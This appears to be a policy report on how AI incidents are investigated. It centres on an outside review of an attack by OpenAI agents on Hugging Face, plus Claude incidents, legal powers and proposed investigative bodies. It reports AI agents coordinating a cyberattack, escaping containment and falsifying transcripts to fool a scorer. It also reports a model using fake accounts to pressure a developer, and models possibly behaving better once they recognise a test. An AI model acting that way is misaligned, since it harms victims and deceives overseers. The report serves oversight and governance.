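OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter, or which redactions the reviewers would have resisted more strongly.

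### What the return visits changed

The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got about 200, along with the full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first report, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

On August 3, the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also offered to continue with the data they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. After the second visit, the reviewers understood much better how agents had reasoned about the ethics of the attack, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. OpenAI collected a fuller set of transcripts only after the reviewers had shown that most of the attack was missing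 from the first set.

The new transcripts considerably changed the reviewers' understanding of what had happened. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in messages, was a stage of some large project. It was actually an agent's name, usually that of a coordinator that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The reviewers could now also put the agents' joint projects in order, and they found the falsified entries.

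If OpenAI had ended the review after the planned two days, the public would have learned none of this from the reviewers. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. But an investigator who needs an invitation to finish the work is in a weak position, particularly when the first set of evidence leaves out most of the relevant activity.

### Was the review independent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They had unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI's researchers answered their questions while the company was still conducting its own investigation of the incident. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, so there might have been no outside review if the reviewers had insisted on much stronger terms.

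Senator Blumenthal was much harsher in his September letter. Citing *The New York Times*, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only a single week. The formal review period was 18 days, but virtually all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so in practice he was right about the week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the reviewers' requests and whether it had given them data about the German wiki. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

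Blumenthal warned that OpenAI's next model would be harder to investigate, citing a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Redwood's part in the review evidently didn't stop Shlegeris from publicly raising concerns about OpenAI within two weeks of the report.

Online commentators disagreed about whether the review could be called independent. One argued that no other industry would use that word for a report if the company under investigation could redact it and the reviewers relied on that company for free computing and future access. This critic wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Another objected that the questions were too narrow and the team too small. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return for more data, and said their report was much better than OpenAI's account alone.

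The two sides are partly judging different things. The reviewers could reach their own conclusions about the agents, and their explanation of the attack differed from the one OpenAI had given in July. But they had no permission to judge the company, so OpenAI's answer is still the only one available on why it restarted its tests after the July 4 compromise.

### METR's terms with other developers

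METR had already tried a broader arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. Because four companies took part, one that held back much more than the others would have risked standing out.

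METR has since published several reviews of Anthropic, with varying levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research.

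| Review | Developer's power over publication | How the developer used it |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, May 2026 | Each could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared | METR found no important redactions beyond those it described |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | It limited raw excerpts to thirty and removed some methods and training details |
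| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | It redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say so, and say whether its findings depended on it | It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but didn't use it. In November it had less formal power but cut far more, probably because METR had seen far more secrets. Investigators with deeper access usually know more that they can't publish, so developers that grant it should expect more arguments about redaction.

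Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it could disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

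Readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for outsiders to simply "verify" or "audit" a developer's claims, because companies don't make standard claims that anyone can cleanly check. If evaluators rely on judgment that nobody else can examine, the field can't develop proper standards. The same applies to incidents. A financial auditor can withhold a client's records and still point to accepted accounting rules, but investigators have no comparable rules yet for deciding why an agent attacked someone.

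### Has the inquiry into Claude's incidents reported?

On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four Claude incidents. The terms are better than OpenAI's in several ways. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and the initial agreement runs for eight weeks, with an extension possible if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, which is welcome but weaker than a contractual right to continue.

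November 4 was eight weeks after the announcement. On November 23, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents, and on December 5 its home page featured none. The inquiry covers four models, so it may need more time. Anthropic's summary of the agreement addresses access and time, but not who can redact the findings or decide when they are published.

In October, Anthropic went further with METR's general risk assessments, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that the team has six people, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. The November redactions show that a company can still control much of what the public reads after giving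 up its veto.

### Who has a stake in the findings?

Developers are the obvious suspects, but everyone else who could investigate an AI incident may also have reasons to prefer one answer.

| Actor | Reason for bias | Finding it may prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liability, reputation, trade secrets | A faulty test setup or a weak victim, with training sound |
| Harmed company | Liability to its own users, and its business with the developer or the developer's rivals | A dangerous model, or a mild account if the developer is a valued customer |
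| Paid forensic firm | Fees, repeat work and instructions from the client's lawyers | A narrow report that does the client little damage |
| Evaluator that built the test | Its own mistakes, and developers as customers | An honest technical slip that nobody could easily have spotted |
| Government body that runs similar tests | Its own mistakes, and its relations with developers | A surprising model, with its own precautions adequate |
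| Nonprofit reviewer | Future access, and its own earlier assessments | A serious incident that a cooperative developer handled responsibly |

Hugging Face has several possible conflicts of interest. OpenAI was its customer in July. Hugging Face also hosts open-weight models that compete with OpenAI's, so it could gain if customers lost faith in closed ones. By October, it was in early discussions with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, about working with Anthropic as an outside evaluator. These conflicts don't cast doubt on Hugging Face's server logs, but the company would be a poor choice to decide alone why OpenAI's model behaved as it did.

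Irregular, the security company that built the tests in which Claude attacked real systems, investigated itself. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* admits that its staff chose a fictional company name that matched a real internet domain, and that internet access was on by mistake. These admissions reflect badly on Irregular, but the company also tests models for the leading developers, and it waited to publish its account until all the relevant customers had commented in public, "out of respect for their respective processes".

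Irregular wrote that models had mistaken the real domain for part of the exercise, and that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour. Anthropic was harsher in its September assessment, calling Claude Opus 4.7 reckless for attacking a company that the model had recognised as real, while almost never questioning whether it was allowed to. An outside investigator may therefore judge a model less harshly than its developer does. Both companies had something to explain when Anthropic carried out its first review, in July, in collaboration with Irregular.

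The UK AI Security Institute has a similar conflict of interest. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so Anthropic could blame the test and the institute could blame the model. Both agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Those models may have had better training, or they may have realised that they were being tested. A developer would be more comfortable with the first explanation, and the public would have been less likely to hear the second if Anthropic had investigated alone.

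METR has conflicts of interest too, although developers' money isn't the main one. It relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, so it would have a conflict if it investigated the institute's test. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

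METR's earlier work may be a bigger problem for its independence. On June 26, it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face about two weeks later. In March, it had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had caused the fourth Claude incident in January, but Anthropic had not yet found the incident at the time of the review. A METR investigator who finds that either model was more dangerous than it seemed may have to criticise a colleague's assessment.

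### Which safeguards would have helped?

Letting someone other than OpenAI set the scope would have been the most useful change in July. Hugging Face might have asked whether the agents had copied data by a route its own logs didn't cover. A neutral body would surely have asked why the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily and could have refused, but publishing the questions from the start would have made any refusal public. METR came close to this by publishing its framework beforehand and later listing the questions that OpenAI's terms left out.

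The scope should also cover how long the investigation lasts. The July reviewers had a good test of whether their evidence was complete, and the first set of transcripts failed it. A contract could require the investigation to continue until the evidence passes such a test, so that the developer can't end it by not inviting the investigators back.

Pooled funding would have made less difference to METR's independence. Developers would pay into a common fund, and someone independent of them would choose and pay the investigator. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, and OpenAI's credits were worth about 0.6% of that. OpenAI's influence over METR came from controlling its access. A fund would do more for a commercial forensic firm, or for an evaluator like Irregular that relies on developers for business.

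Disclosing the terms worked well and had little downside for OpenAI. Most criticisms of the review rest on limits that Wijk and colleagues described themselves. Without that description, readers might have taken the absence of findings about OpenAI's security as good news. But readers still can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown.

Redaction needs tighter limits than any of METR's agreements have set. A contract could allow redactions only for stated reasons, such as security, privacy or trade secrets, and let an outside arbiter with access to the full text settle disputes. OpenAI would then have had to defend its limit of thirty excerpts, perhaps by arguing that rivals could learn more about its training from a hundred, and the arbiter could have tested that claim. The arbiter could also have read the reasons for reducing the 7.5% estimate and told the public whether they justified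 the reduction. The harmed company's technical experts could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, although a company that competes with the developer might have to send an outside expert instead.

A right to publish dissent would protect investigators' conclusions, and METR's November disagreement with Anthropic shows that a reviewer can use such a right even when the developer controls the evidence. It would have helped less with the problem in the August footnote, because reviewers who soften their wording out of worry about future access are already free to be blunter. A developer could ease that worry by committing in advance to let outsiders, chosen by someone else, investigate every serious incident. In the meantime, it could publish its objections beside the investigators' text without trying to change the tone. OpenAI had plenty of room to give its side in its own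 August report.

Strict recusal would probably have excluded METR from the July review, because it had just evaluated one of the models. Few other groups had the skills to replace it at a day's notice. It would be easier to follow a narrower rule that lets people who assessed a model before release answer questions about it, but not lead the investigation or approve the findings. If a test run by Irregular or the UK institute goes wrong, the organization that ran it should likewise hand over its logs and explain the test's design, but let someone else write the conclusions.

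## What can public authorities compel today, and what new body is proposed?

METR and Redwood Research could only ask OpenAI for evidence, but some public authorities can compel the company to provide it. The United States has no agency with a duty to investigate AI incidents, so the authorities interested in the July attack had to use powers that lawmakers created for other purposes, such as catching criminals or protecting consumers.

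| Authority | What it can demand | How fast | What it did about OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and federal prosecutors | Records and testimony through a grand jury, and searches with a judge's warrant | A request to preserve records can go out the same day | Received a report from Hugging Face |
| State attorneys general | Documents and written answers, under consumer-protection law | Alabama allowed 25 days | Fifteen asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama issued a subpoena |
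| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | The committee sets the date, but a court fight can take months | Hawley planned an inquiry by his Senate subcommittee |
| Individual members of Congress | Nothing | They can only suggest a date | Sent letters, some of which OpenAI partly answered |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents and access to models | It sets a deadline in each request | Received an incident report about the German wiki |

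### Was the July attack a crime?

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and fourteen other states. The law lets federal investigators require a cloud or communications provider to keep its existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a court order. In July, this could have protected the logs at Modal and at the outside storage service within hours.

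It is less clear that anyone committed a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. But in many of the reported incidents, nobody asked the agent to hack anything (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). If no person intended the break-in, prosecutors may have nobody to charge and may struggle to get a warrant. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents.

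That would give the FBI a clearer role, but it would also give OpenAI's staff a strong reason to say nothing. And because grand jury evidence is secret, Hugging Face might never see what prosecutors found.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the House Oversight Committee on December 2 that existing law could do more. He said that because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, the law can require them to take reasonable care. He also wants the Federal Trade Commission to use its powers against deceptive business practices. Neither approach requires proof that someone meant to hack Hugging Face. But a deception case would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers, and the commission could win without finding out why the agents attacked.

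### Alabama's subpoena

The fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of material and warned that a court could penalise it for losing evidence. The letter came too late for the shortest-lived evidence, but if OpenAI had been deleting transcripts after 30 days, the letter arrived five days before the first ones from the campaign against Hugging Face would have been deleted.

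On August 20, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to answer 16 requests by September 14. The requests cover the July attack, the tests behind it, any other intrusion by an OpenAI agent, and notes that agents left for later versions of themselves. This covers far more than the 18 days that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine.

The subpoena also deals with missing evidence better than their agreement did. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI has to say who destroyed it, when and why. Someone responsible for the answers has to swear that the search was complete and that nobody hid or altered anything. An honest employee could still swear to an incomplete search, as Boeing's experience suggests, but the oath gives the company a reason to search properly the first time.

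The subpoena's technical instructions are better suited to a dispute about emails. OpenAI must convert most documents, except spreadsheets and databases, into page images and deliver them on discs or a hard drive. A transcript of several million tokens would be almost useless as page images. Alabama also wants a fingerprint of each file made with MD5, an old formula for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same fingerprint. Read literally, the request for all materials relating to the pre-release model could cover its weights, which should not be kept on a hard drive in a state office. Alabama doesn't ask for a supervised way to run the model, which is what investigators needed most.

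Alabama's demand has a narrow legal basis. It cites one state statute, on deceptive trade practices, and no federal law, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. OpenAI could argue that an internal security test was not trade with Alabama's consumers.

OpenAI's answers to the subpoena go to Alabama, and Hugging Face has no right to see them. Ashley Taylor, a partner at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, expects the state to share them with other states and consider whether they support a legal claim (*OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers will have read the requests with that in mind.

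### Congress and the missing logs

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic to release their logs and answer questions.

OpenAI replied on August 31 without the logs. It referred Casar to its Black Hat talk, its blog post and the reports by outside researchers, Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar (2026) called this insufficient, writing that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He listed questions OpenAI had not answered, such as how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the stolen data, and whether the company had shared anything with law enforcement. Anthropic also withheld its logs and did not fully answer most of the questions, according to *Casar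 Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar gave both companies until September 15 to improve their responses.

Raw logs of an attack are dangerous to publish because they contain working exploits and possibly live credentials, like the one HiddenLayer found among the agents' public files. That danger doesn't explain why members of Congress, or experts working for them, couldn't read the logs in a secure room. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that Representative Doris Matsui, who received the same reply, also didn't get the logs.

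In the Senate, Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on September 9 to ask for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and whether METR and Redwood had seen the instructions given to the agents for the whole operation. He wanted answers by September 24. According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Hawley announced an investigation by a Senate subcommittee and sent 16 questions, due on October 1. As a member of the Senate majority, Hawley was better placed than Casar or Blumenthal to follow up with a subpoena.

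That could change in the House. At the December 2 hearing, Democrats promised to start investigating AI companies in January. Before the midterm elections, they had discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, although some Democrats on existing committees might not want to share their role. About six months after the attack, such a committee could order OpenAI to produce the logs that Casar couldn't get.

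House members also started an AI safety caucus in November, and seven of its 26 founders are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes plans to bring developers, experts and officials together after AI security incidents, but a caucus cannot compel any of them to attend.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

Some laws require developers to report incidents without waiting for a letter. They differ a lot in what counts.

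| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force? | Would the July attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 | A state official said no |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From January 2027 | Too early, and probably no |
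| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2026 | Arguably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |

California's deadlines, set out by Mayer Brown (2025), run from the day the developer discovers the incident. The state defines an incident narrowly, with four triggers. Two require a death or injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke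 it and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Based on what the public knew, he was right about the first three triggers. But 16 days later, Wijk and colleagues published evidence of falsified transcripts, which bears on the fourth. A lawyer could argue that the fourth trigger applies because the tests were designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could also argue that it doesn't, because the agents that explained their actions were trying to fool an automated scorer, and somebody would have to show that this made a catastrophe more likely. The developer is the first to decide whether the trigger applies.

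The state has few ways to check that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to O'Melveny, large developers risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

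A report to California wouldn't necessarily help the harmed company. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the law lets the state share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not with the harmed company, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Even the legislature may get a version with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the emergency office will publish an annual report on the incidents reported to it, which may help researchers spot patterns but will come too late for anyone trying to save logs.

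New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Lawmakers rewrote the state's act to follow California's definitions closely, so an attack like July's would probably raise the same argument about deception.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has the most useful rule about evidence: providers must tell the authorities before making changes that could affect the investigation. They don't have to wait for permission, so a developer could still retrain a model an hour after emailing the authorities. The rule only works if someone reads the email in time and can order a halt. It also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's agents, which were taking a security test.

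Article 55 fits better. It covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines for its signatories. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model, the first report is due five days after the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25.

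Whether OpenAI had to report the attack is unsettled, because the model that drove most of it was never on the market. But about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the whole incident fell outside the rule.

OpenAI publicly named its models a day after connecting them to the July attack, so a duty to report would have mattered less there than in the German wiki and Services Australia cases, where the victims waited much longer.

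### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has stronger powers than any US body in the table. It can demand documents, and if these aren't enough to check compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The developer must then provide access through an interface or other technical means, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market.

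In principle, the Commission could appoint a team with METR's skills and let it run GPT-5.6 Sol on terms that OpenAI didn't write. The Commission might not have authority over the main model, for the same reason that the reporting duty is disputed.

These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, after the attack. The Next Web notes that the AI Office publishes nothing about whether the Commission has used them on OpenAI, so outsiders don't know. An unpublicised investigation might still change OpenAI's behaviour, but Hugging Face and other developers would learn little from it.

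### The proposals

In an article for *The Guardian*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigative body. They argued that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

The proposal described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) is based partly on the transport board. The new body could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only after an incident met clear triggers, and would limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority over others.

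The limit on scope should still let an investigator trace causes that came before the harm. If "the incident" had meant only July 9 to 13, the five days the harm lasted, the body would have missed the message boards in May, the alert on June 27 and the decision to restart the tests.

In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board, a proposal DiMolfetta links to a series of technology outages. Related proposals would add safeguards for the government's own AI agents and improve coordination between technology companies and CISA. It makes sense for one board to cover both cyber and AI incidents, because an AI agent's break-in leaves much the same traces on a victim's servers as a person's does. But a board that spends most of its time on outages may not hire anyone who can trace an agent's behaviour back to its training. The board would also need the power to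 compel records, or it would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. Its members would include appointees of security and economic agencies, independent experts and people from AI companies. They would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. The board's listed duties are to develop tests and good practice, not to investigate incidents. The bill relies on a database of voluntary reports to cover incidents.

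Investigators might value another provision of the bill more. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to each powerful model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. If a model later caused harm, the government could already have access to it and wouldn't have to take the developer's word about which version it was testing. This would have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol in July but not with the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no co-sponsors.

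The AI Kill Switch Act would do more to protect evidence. It would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The homeland security secretary could also order a model shut down after certain incidents. Investigators would want any such order to require copying the running agents' memory before the shutdown. The bill was still in committee in early September.

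The SAFE AI Act, which three House members from both parties outlined in November, focuses on prevention. It would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed measures closer to an investigation, asking Congress to require reports of serious incidents and to give independent evaluators the access they need.

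California has enacted two laws that could supply investigators, though neither creates an investigative body. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. The state could later ask people from either group to examine an incident, if lawmakers gave them a right to the evidence.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed in September, will bring in outside auditors sooner. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors who check controls might ask why OpenAI restarted its tests after July 4, but the announced plan doesn't assign them to investigate an attack on another company.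 The developers will also choose and pay the auditors. A developer could still ask its auditor to look into an incident, much as OpenAI invited METR.

### Objections to a new body

Few people can investigate a model's behaviour, and most of them work for developers or for groups that depend on developers for access. Government salaries are unlikely to attract them. Warner's bill would address this by letting industry experts sit on the board under recusal rules, while Arnold and Llerena would bring in outside groups case by case. Either approach could work for a handful of serious investigations a year, since the July review managed with only three investigators. The shortage of investigators is a good reason to keep the body small and its triggers strict. It also favours one national body over fifty state ones, since a state such as Alabama is unlikely to have anyone who can interpret a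 chain of thought.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. A body that collected transcripts and training records from every major developer would attract spies, and the government's security record is not reassuring. In October, Nextgov/FCW reported that a leak had exposed contact details and sensitive job information at the Department of Homeland Security. Warner's bill allows closed sessions for proprietary information, but these don't protect files from hackers. The body should therefore copy as little as possible and do most of its work on the developer's premises. It would still need its own sealed copy of the key transcripts, because the developer has a reason to change them.

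Developers can already fairly complain about duplication. Casar's group sent 23 questions, Hawley 16 and Blumenthal seven, and Alabama made 16 requests, for a total of 62 demands about overlapping events, not counting those from the other states and the European Commission. The senders want different things, so OpenAI couldn't have satisfied them all with one document. A single body that published a thorough factual account would make many of the questions unnecessary. It couldn't replace a criminal case or a lawsuit, and Congress would be unwise to give it a priority that let it delay either one.

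Political pressure affects the current inquiries as much as it would affect a new body. All fifteen attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans. They accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and asked it to preserve the evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) referred to the company's "complete lack of oversight" when it announced its investigation. These officials may turn out to be right about OpenAI, but investigators who begin with a conclusion will find it hard to get candid answers.

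A permanent law would give a new body some protection. In *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to put that board into law. Congress never did, so an acting secretary was able to dismiss all its members by memo in 2025. Fixed terms and members from both parties would also help, but only to a degree. The National Transportation Safety Board has both, and President Trump still dismissed one of its members in May 2025.

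The last objection is that companies will report less if reporting leads to an investigation. They may also search less for incidents, since a developer can't report what it hasn't found. Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching its own transcripts, and punishing it for what it found would discourage further searches. But voluntary reporting has already failed some victims, including the Australian government. A sensible law would penalise late reporting and hiding evidence more heavily than the incident itself, and would keep the investigators' conclusions out of damages suits, as aviation law does.

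The same worry applies to staff. The attorneys general, including Alabama's, told OpenAI not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. Seventeen days later, Alabama ordered OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The state may only want to interview them, but an engineer could easily decide it is safer not to put a worry in writing, and an investigator would then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew. A new body could avoid this by taking confidential reports from staff and asking the company for the concerns without the names.

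## Who should lead, and how would the investigation run?

Nobody led the whole July investigation. Hugging Face investigated its own servers, OpenAI investigated its models, and METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour within limits that OpenAI set. A single investigation would need a leader, and six kinds of organisation could plausibly do the job.

| Possible leader | Speed | Technical skill | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Protection of secrets |
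|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed company | Immediate, on its own systems | Good on servers, usually weak on models | Its own logs | Low, since its own security may be at fault | None, short of a lawsuit | Good for its own, but the developer may not trust it |
| Developer | Fast, once it knows | Best on its own model | Weights, transcripts and training records | Lowest | Only over its own staff | Very good |
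| Joint team | Fast, once both agree terms | Good on both | Both companies' evidence | Mixed, because the two interests conflict | Only what the agreement provides | Depends on a confidentiality agreement |
| Hired forensic firm | Hours or days | Good on intrusions | Whatever the client provides | Depends on who pays and directs it | None | Very good |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Days or weeks | Good on model behaviour | Whatever the developer grants | Moderate | None | Good, often at the cost of publication |
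| Public board | Slow, unless staff are on call | Has to hire or borrow it | Broad, if the law provides it | Highest, unless the government has a stake | Subpoenas | Legal protection, but an attractive target for spies |

The harmed company is often the first to see the damage, and it can protect its own systems without asking anyone. Hugging Face had shut out the agents a week before it knew whose they were. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that relied on its own monitoring would probably miss many incidents that other people notice.

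Only the developer can stop every copy of a model that runs on its servers, including copies that may be damaging other companies. It also has the records needed to trace the model's actions back to its training. These are good reasons to let the developer lead the investigation for a few days while the harm is spreading. The case for letting it lead is weaker once the harm has stopped because, as Ezell and colleagues note, developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

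A joint team would combine the evidence held by each company from the start, which OpenAI and Hugging Face did not do until July 20. But if the two companies disagreed, nobody on the team could break the tie. They might also agree to leave out facts that embarrass them both, and readers would have no way of noticing.

A forensic firm can start within hours if it is already on contract, and its staff know how to handle evidence that may end up in court. It would be most useful if both companies hired it on terms like the payment card industry's, which stop the client from directing the work. However, it usually traces intruders rather than explaining why a model did something.

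A nonprofit such as METR is better at that. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A nonprofit can also join early, as Wijk and colleagues did while OpenAI's understanding of the attack was still changing. But a nonprofit can't force a developer to hand over evidence or to let it publish what it finds.

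A public board could lead and run the investigation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a smaller version, an investigation framework that the Aspen Policy Academy wrote for Utah's AI office. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more powerful agency, which would have some white-box access and could order developers to improve their security, though only in cases that threaten national security.

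A board could start investigations quickly. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, for example, describes a workforce that operates around the clock. But a new board would be slow in its first years, while it hired people who understood AI models.

### A different leader for each phase

No candidate in the table is best at everything, but different stages of the investigation need different strengths. Whoever controls an affected system should lead its containment, since waiting for permission prolongs the harm. The harmed company blocks the agent's access, the deployer stops the agent, and the developer looks for other copies doing the same thing.

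Each company should then copy its own evidence, while one outside coordinator keeps a list of what exists and who has it. An outsider who understands models should lead the search for the cause, with the developer's engineers running the tests. The public report should come from someone neither company can overrule. METR's framework supports using outsiders in the worst cases, and The Decoder reports that METR would accept narrower initial investigations that give the public basic facts sooner. The four phases and the coordinator role are inferences from the July case, not part of METR's proposal.

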